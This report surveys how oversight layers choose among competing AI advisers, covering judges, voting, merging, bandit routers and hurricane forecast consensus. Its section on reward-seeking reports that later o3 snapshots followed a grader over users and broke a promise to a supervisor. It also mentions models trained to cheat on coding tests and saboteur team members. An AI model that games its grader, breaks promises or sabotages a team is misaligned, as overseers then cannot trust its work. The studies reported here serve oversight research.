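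Random errors that average out to zero do little harm over a long period, but consistent errors don't cancel out. If the meters miss one shortfall in three, CCO may hold the recorded rate at 2% while the true rate is 3%, or about 263 hours a year. If the desk knows what fraction of shortfalls the meters miss, it can lower its target to 1.33% to bring the true rate down to 2%. To learn that fraction, somebody has to check a sample of hours independently.

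The CCO experiments avoided much of this difficulty. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained a planted flaw, while a real operator might learn of it only after an attack. In the games, a language model counted the violations during play, so the violation rates match their targets only according to that model's count.

Bans have the same weakness. If the seller's minimum has risen to $90 but the platform's records still show $85, a control layer will approve a sale at $85 and log no violation. Shi and colleagues distinguish between constraints that are visible to the control layer and those that are not, and the layer can enforce only the visible ones.

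A rule can also measure the wrong thing. The regulator counts hours with thin reserves, so a brief, minor shortfall counts the same as one that causes a blackout. Advisers that minimise cost will tend to use the 175 permitted hours when reserves are most expensive, which is often when the grid is under most strain and a failure would do most harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that CCO is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions. The desk could add such a check by rejecting any plan whose reserves fall below a fixed minimum, even if permitted hours remain.

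## Experiments on picking the best answer from several language models

Most of the selection rules described so far learn from past results. A desk without such results can still have a judge read the plans and pick one. Several recent experiments test how well this works with language models, mostly on exam questions and writing tasks, and compare it with voting and with merging the answers into a new one.

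### How good a judge has to be

Maryanskyy and colleagues place judges on a scale that runs from random choice to perfect choice. Let M be the average quality of all the candidate answers, O the average quality of the best candidate in each round, and Q the average quality of the answers the judge picks. Selector quality is

s = (Q − M) / (O − M),

which is 0 for a random pick and 1 for a judge that always finds the best candidate. Judging pays only if the picks are better than the answers of the best single adviser. If μ is that adviser's average quality, the judge has to exceed the crossover threshold

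s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose engineers grade the desk's plans out of 100, and A averages 70, B 60 and C 50, so their mean, M, is 60. Different systems do best in different hours, and the best plan each hour averages 80. The threshold is then (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A judge with a selector quality of 0.75 picks plans that average 75, which is 5 points better than always following A. A judge with a selector quality of 0.25 picks plans that average 65, so the desk would do better to always follow A.

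A weak adviser matters much more when the judge is poor. If the desk dropped C, M would rise to 65, while O might fall to 78. The better judge's picks would still average about 75, but the worse judge's would improve from 65 to 68.

Real judges can fall below the threshold. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) had a language model choose between answers to biomedical questions from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. On short factual questions, the judge's picks scored 0.672, while always using the best of the three models would have scored 0.678. The difference is tiny, but the layer paid for three answers and a judge and gained nothing. Predicting this would have required graded answers from each model.

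### Judging, voting and merging on 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared the methods on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics, mathematics and creative writing. In the main test, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. The researchers then produced a final answer in one of three ways: three other models compared the answers in pairs and picked the best, the three models that wrote the answers voted for the best, or Claude Sonnet merged all three answers into a new one. The win rate measures how often judges preferred the final answer to a single answer from Claude Opus, so 0.5 means no improvement.

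| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku | Judges pick | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges pick | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Writers vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |

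The original judges scored answers they had picked themselves, which favours judging. When independent judges did the scoring, the order of the methods stayed nearly the same, but the gaps between them shrank by 53 to 67%. For example, judging's lead over merging fell from 0.631 to 0.299. The judged team's win rate fell by about a quarter.

Even the independent scores are rough. Of the two independent judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash called 77% of its comparisons ties and GLM-5 called 50% ties. The researchers left a third judge out of their main estimate because it called nearly everything a tie. The original judges also disagreed about the size of the effect. The judged team's win rate was 0.958 based on Claude Sonnet's preferences and 0.595 based on DeepSeek's. No people rated the answers, so the experiment measures language models' preferences.

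The team with the best result included a weak model, Claude Haiku, and was also the cheapest. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weaker candidate makes the best one easier to spot. However, they had not planned this comparison, and replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku also changed which companies' models were on the team.

### Right answers that the system does not report

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can check whether someone in a group gave the right answer but the group failed to choose it. Ji, Li and colleagues did this with 2,450 difficult medical questions in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026). One copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 39.9% correctly, and a vote among five copies reached 41.1%. An "open committee", in which the five copies read each other's answers and revised their own before a final judge decided, reached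 42.2% but used more than ten times as much computing as a single answer.

In the tests with several copies, at least one of the five first answers was right more often than the final answer was, by 13.1 to 14.4 percentage points. On the selector-quality scale, the vote scores about 0.08 and the committee about 0.15. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the committee still reported that common wrong answer 73% of the time. In a separate test, groups of five talked for six full rounds, which cost 33 to 49 times as much as a single agent and brought no consistent improvement.

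These results conflict with the assumption of Maryanskyy and colleagues that copies of one model give answers too similar for a judge to choose between. The judges did call every comparison between their three copies of Opus a tie, but Ji and colleagues' copies of DeepSeek disagreed often enough that a perfect selector could have gained about 15 points. An exam question forces each copy to commit to one option, unlike an essay on organ allocation, and an answer key can separate two answers that a judge finds equally good.

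### When a judge can recognise the right answer

To test how well a judge can recover such answers, Ji and colleagues collected at least 16 attempts at each of more than 15,000 exam questions. A judge then ranked the attempts within groups of eight by reading the reasoning, without labels for the chosen option. The researchers measured the judge's reliability as the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%.

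The judge's reliability depended on how often the answering model got the question right. On questions where correct attempts were rarest, the judge did worse than a coin toss, because it found the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing. Its reliability rose steeply as correct attempts became more common, and was halfway to its highest level when 14.7% of attempts were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the halfway point was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones.

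To check whether the judge only found it easier to rank groups that contained more correct attempts, the researchers gave it groups with exactly two correct attempts and six wrong ones. The pattern remained, with a halfway point of 12.2%. Questions that models seldom answer correctly also seem to produce wrong reasoning that is hard to tell from right reasoning, so a judge is least reliable on the hard questions where an oversight layer most needs help.

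The judge did use the reasoning. On a smaller set of difficult groups, its reliability was 68% when it saw both the reasoning and the answer, and about 65% when it saw only one of them. When the researchers paired each answer with the reasoning from another attempt, reliability fell to 48%.

### Combining votes with rankings

Voting picks an answer by how often it appears, and a judge picks one by how convincing it is. Ji and colleagues combined the two by giving each of eight attempts a weight based on its rank. In one version, the top-ranked attempt gets 8² = 64, the second 7² = 49, and the rest 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. The system adds the weights for each answer and reports the one with the highest total.

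Suppose five of eight attempts say demand will stay below 500 megawatt-hours and three say it will pass 500. A vote picks "below". If the judge ranks the three dissenters first, second and fourth, "above" gets 64 + 49 + 25 = 138 and "below" gets 66, so the minority wins. If the judge ranks one dissenter first and the other two last, "above" gets 64 + 4 + 1 = 69 and "below" gets 135, so the majority wins.

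The researchers applied the rules to the same 81,390 groups of eight attempts, taken from 16,278 questions:

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by rank | 70.8–70.9% |

The judge's first choice beat voting by 6 to 8 percentage points on questions where correct attempts were rare or moderately common. Even an unreliable judge can help when the right answer is rare, because a vote almost never picks it. But where more than 62.5% of attempts, but not all, were correct, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than voting, because the judge sometimes overruled a correct majority. Weighted votes lose less accuracy in such cases.

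With two attempts, a vote cannot settle a disagreement, and the judge's first choice was 13.5 points better than voting. This advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew and was gone at 16. An oversight layer with three advisers is therefore in the range where a judge helps most. However, these tests used repeated attempts by one model, and a desk's three systems may make more varied mistakes.

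The largest gain came from pairing a weak answering model with a stronger judge. When the model Mimo v2.5 answered without its optional reasoning step, a vote among 16 attempts was right on 20% of questions, while the attempt DeepSeek ranked first was right on 58%. DeepSeek used its own reasoning step, so it may have solved some of the questions itself while ranking the attempts.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) found a similar pattern on visual puzzles. Using a judge instead of a majority vote solved seven more puzzles, and in all seven the judge chose a correct minority answer.

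### Getting more out of votes without a judge

A layer can also improve a vote by counting some advisers more than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a paper first posted in 2025, prove which weights are best if the advisers' errors are independent and each question has K possible answers. An adviser that is right with probability x should get a weight of

ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x)).

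For yes-or-no questions, an adviser that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better adviser outweighs five of the weaker ones but not six. With four possible answers, the weights are 3.30 and 1.50, and three weaker advisers can outvote the better one if they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence in this case because wrong answers are spread over three options.

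The layer needs each adviser's accuracy to set these weights. It could get this from a track record, but Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the advisers agree, without knowing any correct answers. Suppose that over many yes-or-no questions A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, A must be 90% accurate, B 80% and C 60%. A has the highest estimated accuracy because it agrees most with the others.

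Their other method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not use the advisers' accuracies. It compares the number of votes for each answer with the number expected if every adviser had seen the others answer differently. Suppose two advisers are always right and two guess at random between two answers. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied at two each. The formula predicts 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, so the right answer wins because it received more votes than predicted. In this example, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, while this method is always right.

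The gains on real questions were smaller. With GPT-4o and three small open models, the weighted vote scored 90.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, compared with 89.3% for an ordinary vote. The best single model scored 91.0%, but an oversight layer without the correct answers would have had no way to identify that model. On questions where at least two models picked the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. Across three datasets and 16 combinations of models, the weighted vote beat the ordinary one in 47 of 48 cases.

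Both methods need a batch of questions with a fixed list of answers. The desk could use them for yes-or-no forecasts, but not for whole plans that don't fit into a few options. If B and C came from the same maker and made the same mistakes, their frequent agreement would make both look more accurate than they are.

### Why teams compromise with their expert

A layer could instead let its advisers discuss the question and agree on an answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of four models do as well as their best member. In one exercise, used for decades with human teams, the members imagine a crash landing on the Moon and rank 15 items by their value for survival. The researchers gave one model NASA's reasoning about the items. The team talked for four rounds, and the members' final answers counted equally.

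Error is the total number of places by which the items are out of order. Experts working alone had an error of about 15, while teams that included one had an error of about 25. Knowing who the expert was made no difference to a team's error, even though the prompt told members to adopt the expert's ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is.

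Discussion itself did little harm, since teams of four experts had an error of 16. The harm came from other members treating the expert's ranking as one more opinion to balance against their own, and experts often compromised too. In one transcript, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another member called these points valid but proposed 8th place as a compromise. A team's error relative to its expert rose with how much it compromised (a correlation of 0.55) and fell with how much it deferred (−0.44). Larger teams also did worse, because the expert had less influence in them.

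Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes this behaviour, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked that training. The Moon exercise also used old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. When an automatically optimised prompt told members to copy the expert exactly, the error fell from 23 to 17, still above the expert's 14 in that test.

Newer models did better on exam questions. Teams that knew which member was best informed on each question beat their best single model on four of five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 36%, compared with 29% for that model. But the researchers had used the answer key to identify the expert, and a team that always copied the expert's answer would have scored 47.5%. The paper's headline loss of 41% is the relative drop from that score to the 28% scored by teams that did not know who the expert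 was.

Compromise also limits the damage a bad member can do. Suppose an item belongs in 4th place and three of the four members put it 8th. If the fourth is an expert who puts it 4th, averaging puts it 7th, while deferring to the expert puts it in the right place. If the fourth is a saboteur who puts it 15th, averaging puts it about 10th, which is 6 places off, while deferring would be 11 places off. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, results hardly suffered. They think dilution explains this too. They did not test a saboteur that the team believed to be its expert, which is the most worrying case for an oversight layer.

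An oversight layer that knows which adviser to trust can avoid the compromise by carrying out that adviser's answer unchanged, but it then loses the compromise's protection against sabotage. A judge that picks one whole answer also lacks this protection, so if a saboteur persuades it, the saboteur's answer is carried out in full.

### What judges get wrong

Judges favour answers like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names made little difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) suggests why. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that they and other models had selected from a shared list, so the candidates had no writing style. With the source hidden, the judges did not favour their own selections. But labelling a selection as the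 judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding names therefore removes one source of bias but leaves another, which is familiar style. The desk should not use the model behind A to judge A's plans.

Some models also favour an answer because of where it appears. In Ai and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first of two options 76% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it close to 50% of the time. Shuffling the order of the answers stops this bias from consistently helping any one adviser.

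Other errors come from the difficulty of the task. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound piece of work from several flawed ones than at comparing a single pair. This is partly expected, since each extra candidate adds another chance of error. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), judges predicted which reusable "skills" would help an agent and which would make it worse, and were right in only 45 to 49% of pairs. Some of the candidate skills were good, but the judges could not tell what effects the skills would have by reading them. Judging the desk's plans may be more like judging these skills than marking an exam question, because the quality of the plans depends on what happens in the next hour.

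### Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven makers on whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.39. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On one dataset the panel was right on 77.7% of items and its best member on 84.2%.

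Newer judges are more accurate, but share even more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
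| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of eleven had the most independent information, but the three strongest judges did better without the other eight. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the same three averaged only 71%. The panel of eleven did best on that set, scoring 71.3%, while the three together scored 68.0%. Weaker judges are worth adding when the strong ones are not much better.

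A panel can also beat all its members despite shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every one of the 21. The 2.6 figure measures how much the judges repeat each other, but the result of a vote also depends on how accurate they are and how far the best one is ahead of the rest.

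### Whether merging answers helps

The studies disagree most about merging answers. Merging was by far the worst method in the 42-task experiment, but in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025), a judge that fused all the candidates into one answer consistently beat a judge that picked the best. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that merged answers differed from the majority answer on only 5 to 7% of questions, but were right in 82 to 86% of those cases. A merged answer can be right even when every candidate is wrong.

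The disagreement is probably due in part to which model writes the merged answers. Maryanskyy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write the merged answers and compared them with answers by Claude Opus, a stronger model. Some of the loss may therefore come from Sonnet's writing rather than from merging.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested merging answers from three models on 100 research questions, using long checklists of what a good answer should contain. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered each question. Grok 4.6 then organised their claims, conflicts and sources into notes, and a second call to Grok 4.6 wrote the final answer from those notes. The merged answers scored 71.0, compared with 70.5 for Opus 5, 64.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Picking one of the three answers at random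 would score 66.0 on average, so merging did 5 points better than that, but its lead over Opus 5 was within the margin of error.

A checklist gives an answer credit for including points that only one candidate made, and the merged answers covered 51% of those points. A judge that compares two whole essays may prefer the more coherent one, even if it covers less. Like the essays, the desk's plans have parts that depend on each other. Suppose A held a small reserve but bought extra power, while B bought little power but held a large reserve. A merged plan could combine A's small reserve with B's small purchase and leave the utility short of both.

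## Experiments with selectors that learn from results

A layer that learns from results can send each task to a single model and use the result to adjust its next choice. It needs only one answer per task, whereas a judge needs an answer from every model before it can compare them. But the layer gets feedback only on the model it chose, which is known as bandit feedback, so it has to explore by sometimes choosing models other than the one that has done best so far.

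### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, the layer represents its beliefs about each adviser's average result as a probability distribution. For each decision, it draws a random value from every adviser's distribution and follows the adviser with the highest draw. It then uses the result to update that adviser's distribution.

Suppose the desk records only whether each hour went well. A's plans went well in 600 of 1,000 hours, B's in 400 of 1,000 and C's in 2 of 5. A's true rate is almost certainly close to 0.6 and B's to 0.4, but C's could easily be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.73. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) calculate in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that a layer using Thompson sampling would follow A 82% of the time, C 18% of the time and B almost never, which matches each adviser's probability of being the best. An ε-greedy rule would try B as often as C,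 although B has almost no chance of being the best.

### Choosing models to play games

Mammadli and colleagues tested Thompson sampling and other selectors on ten open models from four families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models played five two-player games:

- In Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and both do worst if both dare.
- In Colonel Blotto, players divide a budget among several battlefields, and the larger amount wins each one.
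- In Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises.
- In Stag Hunt, cooperation pays best if both players choose it, but going alone is safer.
- The Vickrey auction is a second-price auction with sealed bids.

The selectors tried to maximise net gain, defined as (payoff + 100 − cost)/2, where payoff and the cost of using the model each ranged from 0 to 100.

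No model was best in every game. Llama 3.3, the largest, had the highest payoff in Cournot duopoly but nearly the lowest in Chicken, where the smallest Granite model came first. In Colonel Blotto, all ten models had payoffs within about two points of each other, so choosing well among them could hardly raise the payoff.

Thompson sampling used only the results of past rounds. Two other selectors, RouterDC and Causal LLM Router, relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. In a fourth selector, Llama 3.3 read a log of past rounds and named the model to use next. Each selector played 300 rounds against each of the ten models, with these net gains:

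| Game | Best fixed model | Thompson sampling | RouterDC | Causal LLM Router | Llama 3.3 as selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 91.9 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 75.1 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| Cournot duopoly | 72.6 | 47.7 | 36.2 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Stag Hunt | 90.9 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 46.6 |
| Vickrey auction | 85.8 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 54.4 |

In every game, Thompson sampling had a higher net gain than the other selectors but a lower one than the best fixed model. Its gap to the best fixed model was widest in Cournot duopoly, at 25 points. The formula for net gain implies a cost of about 44 for the sampler and nearly 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the best fixed model in that game, and this difference explains 22 of the 25 points. In Chicken and the Vickrey auction, the sampler earned higher payoffs than the best fixed model but had a higher cost.

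A gap of 25 points is an average regret of 0.25 a round, or 75 over 300 rounds. EXP3's regret bound for ten advisers and 300 rounds is 118, so its guarantee does not rule out a gap this large over such a short run. The comparison between selectors and fixed models is also inexact, because the fixed models' scores include games against the selectors, while the selectors' scores come only from games against fixed models.

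Mammadli and colleagues think embeddings did poorly because two rounds can have almost identical text but need different models. Llama 3.3 did poorly partly because of its cost. In Stag Hunt, it earned a payoff of 87.0, compared with 78.0 for Thompson sampling, but its high costs gave it the lowest net gain.

### When the opponent learns too

The researchers then had the selectors play Cournot duopoly against one another, so each faced an opponent that might also be changing its choices. They added EXP3 and two versions of Thompson sampling that forget old results.

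| Selector | Net gain | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72.4 | 47.1 |
| Thompson sampling with a sliding window | 65.9 | 33.2 |
| Thompson sampling with discounting | 63.1 | 27.5 |
| EXP3 | 60.2 | 22.1 |
| RouterDC | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| Causal LLM Router | 59.1 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.3 as selector | 40.9 | 19.6 |

The methods designed for changing conditions did worse than the plain version, probably in part because 300 rounds produced too few results to discard or discount any. The window held the last 50 rounds, or five per model if the selector used all ten equally. In Cournot duopoly, the standard deviation of a model's payoff was about 1.5 times its mean, so an average of five results has a standard error of nearly 70% of the mean. The discounting method multiplied the weight of past results by 0.99 each round, which keeps the equivalent of at most 100 rounds, or ten per model.

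EXP3's problem was instead that it learned slowly. With ten models and the exploration rate of 0.1 used here, its original version has a learning rate of only 0.01. Even if one model earned 0.2 more than the others in every round, its weight after 300 rounds would be only about 1.8 times that of each other model.

Forgetting also brings no benefit unless the best model changes. It may not change, either because a learning opponent soon settles on one model or because the same model is best against every opponent. The researchers tried only one window and one discount factor, and *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) points out that the best window length depends on the problem.

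Each pair of selectors played only one run. The reported margins of error for net gain are less than one point, but they don't measure how much a second run would differ. Early luck affects which models a selector tries later, so it can influence all 300 rounds. The 6.5-point lead over the sliding-window version is therefore less certain than it looks. The models were also much weaker than today's best, which may differ from each other in other ways.

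*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested forgetting with fewer models and more repeated runs. Its selector chose between Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,824 benchmark questions, and each test ran 20 times. The selector multiplied the weight of old results by 0.997 after each question, which gave it a memory of about 333 questions. It also penalised expensive models more heavily whenever recent spending exceeded a budget, much as CCO raises its penalty after a shortfall.

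In one test, Mistral's quality fell by about 18% for the middle third of the questions. With a moderate budget, the selector cut Mistral's share from 71% to 50%, but raised it only to 54% after the quality recovered. Average quality in the last third was still 97.5% of its level in the first. However, forgetting old results led to overspending in a test with changing prices, where a version without a spending penalty spent up to 5.5 times its budget. Taberner-Miller notes that tuning a selector for a single objective typically leads to no forgetting, which fits the results in Cournot duopoly.

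ParetoBandit can also add a new model while it is running. It sends the new model 20 questions and then treats it like any other. A good, cheap model received a lasting share of the questions within about 142 steps in all 80 runs, and ParetoBandit rejected a bad one every time.

### Learning from one model's answer at a time

Many routers learn from records of how every model did on every question. An operator won't have such records for new questions, because it normally sends each one to a single model. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents BaRP, a router trained using only the chosen model's results. BaRP takes in the question and the weights the user gives to quality and cost. The reward for each choice is the weighted quality minus the weighted cost, and BaRP becomes more likely to repeat choices that earn an above-average reward.

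| Method | Average score on five familiar tasks | Average score on three new tasks | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRP | 73.6 | 66.1 | $0.47 |
| Always the largest model | 70.9 | 64.5 | $3.29 |
| GraphRouter, trained on all models' results | 65.4 | 52.5 | $0.94 |
| RouterDC, trained on all models' results | 63.7 | 44.6 | $0.79 |

BaRP outscored the largest model only because of two sets of factual questions, on which it led by 14 and 5 points. On the other six tasks, the two were within 1.3 points of each other. BaRP's saving is more impressive than its gain in scores, since it cost one-seventh as much as the largest model.

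BaRP's training was easier than real use would be, because it went through its training questions 100 times and could try a different model each time. This let it learn how several models did on the same question, whereas the desk gets only one chance at each hour.

Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, tested their selector in conditions closer to real use, giving it 36,497 questions in 20 successive batches. The selector combined a neural network with an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule to choose among 11 models. Its average reward, which reflected both quality and cost, was about 0.60, compared with 0.52 for always using the cheapest model and 0.32 for choosing at random. It cost about a third as much as choosing for quality alone, but the quality was noticeably lower.

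A layer can also learn whether to use voting, debate or some other way of combining answers. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trained a bandit rule to choose among six such methods for each task. In a simulation, it chose correctly 82% of the time and beat every fixed method. None of the methods beat the strongest single model in separate tests on real benchmarks, though these used just ten questions per method.

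### What fewer grades cost

Bandit feedback still requires somebody to grade the chosen model's answer. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that sends out T questions but can get only m answers graded. After every T/m answers from a model, the algorithm has one of that model's past answers graded. It picks the answer whose grade will provide the most information, usually one to a question unlike those already covered.

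If there are K models and d numbers describe each question, the layer's regret is at most proportional to

d × T × √(K/m),

leaving out logarithms. Halving the number of grades therefore multiplies the bound by √2, an increase of 41%. Halving the bound takes four times as many grades. If the layer grades every model's answer to each of m questions, the factor √K disappears.

The researchers tested this with six models, 60,000 questions and 40 numbers per question. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound for single grades exceeds the largest possible regret unless the layer can afford at least 9,600 grades. Measured regret was much lower:

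| Questions graded | Regret when grading only the chosen model's answer | Regret when grading all six answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 2,000 | 3,084 | 441 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 128 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 74 |

Halving the number of graded questions from 20,000 to 10,000 raised regret by 17% with single grades and by 74% with all six. The 41% is the change in the worst-case bound, so both results are consistent with it.

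Grading all six answers to 1,000 questions (6,000 grades) led to less than half the regret of 20,000 single grades. One reason is that a layer under bandit feedback has to use weaker models to learn about them. A layer that can cheaply obtain every model's answer may therefore do better by grading all the answers to fewer questions. Choosing informative past questions to grade mattered mainly with single grades, where it reduced regret by 25% at 20,000 grades compared with grading the latest question.

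Sometimes a user can say which of two answers is better but cannot give either a reliable score. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) studies routers that learn from such comparisons.

### Whether models aim at whoever scores them

In these routing tests, no model could learn to change its answers to win more work, and the earlier wagering tests had the same limitation. Yet the proofs about strategic advisers assume that an adviser cares about how the layer scores it. Ordinary behaviour reveals little about whether a model does, because a model that tries to please its grader acts just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

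Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models follow the grader or the user by changing what the models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The size of the difference is called the grader gap.

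The researchers applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a single run of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever a grader scores highly. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

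A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy believed that the grader wanted the task finished while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each broke its promise:

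| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it would look more honest than the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, training to cheat raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

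The o3 evidence comes from one training run of a model much less capable than today's best, and mostly from short coding tasks. The snapshots had no safety training. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, although such changes would not easily explain why the gap grew during training.

A grader used in training also differs from a selection rule. The experiment did not offer the models more influence or more work, so it does not show that an adviser in use would misreport to be chosen. It also does not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also consider similar motives, which carry different risks. A more direct test for the desk would give two copies of an adviser opposite beliefs about what the selection rule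 rewards and compare their plans.

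## Forecasting services that sit above competing models

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) is an oversight layer staffed by people. For each tropical storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, NHC forecasters compare the predictions of many models and issue one official forecast. It covers the storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum sustained wind speed). Officials rely on it when deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

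The theory of selection fits hurricane forecasting better than it fits electricity purchasing. The National Hurricane Center's choice of model does not affect a storm's path, and forecasters have full feedback because they can later measure every model's error. The feedback comes late, however. Forecasters issue a new forecast every six hours, looking up to five days ahead, so they issue about 20 forecasts for a storm before they can score the first five-day prediction.

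### From many models to one forecast

The National Hurricane Center uses several kinds of forecast models. Physics-based models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models rely on how past storms behaved, and AI models learn patterns from decades of weather data. Consensus models combine the forecasts of other models.

Some advice arrives too late to use, as in an example from the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In the forecast cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC, NHC publishes its forecast at 15:00, but the main American global model, the GFS, does not finish running until about 16:00. The forecasters therefore use the GFS run from six hours earlier and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength.

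The simplest consensus is an equally weighted average. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, lists six members for the main track average, TVCN, which can be computed when at least two are available. One of the six is Google DeepMind's model.

### How HCCA weights its members

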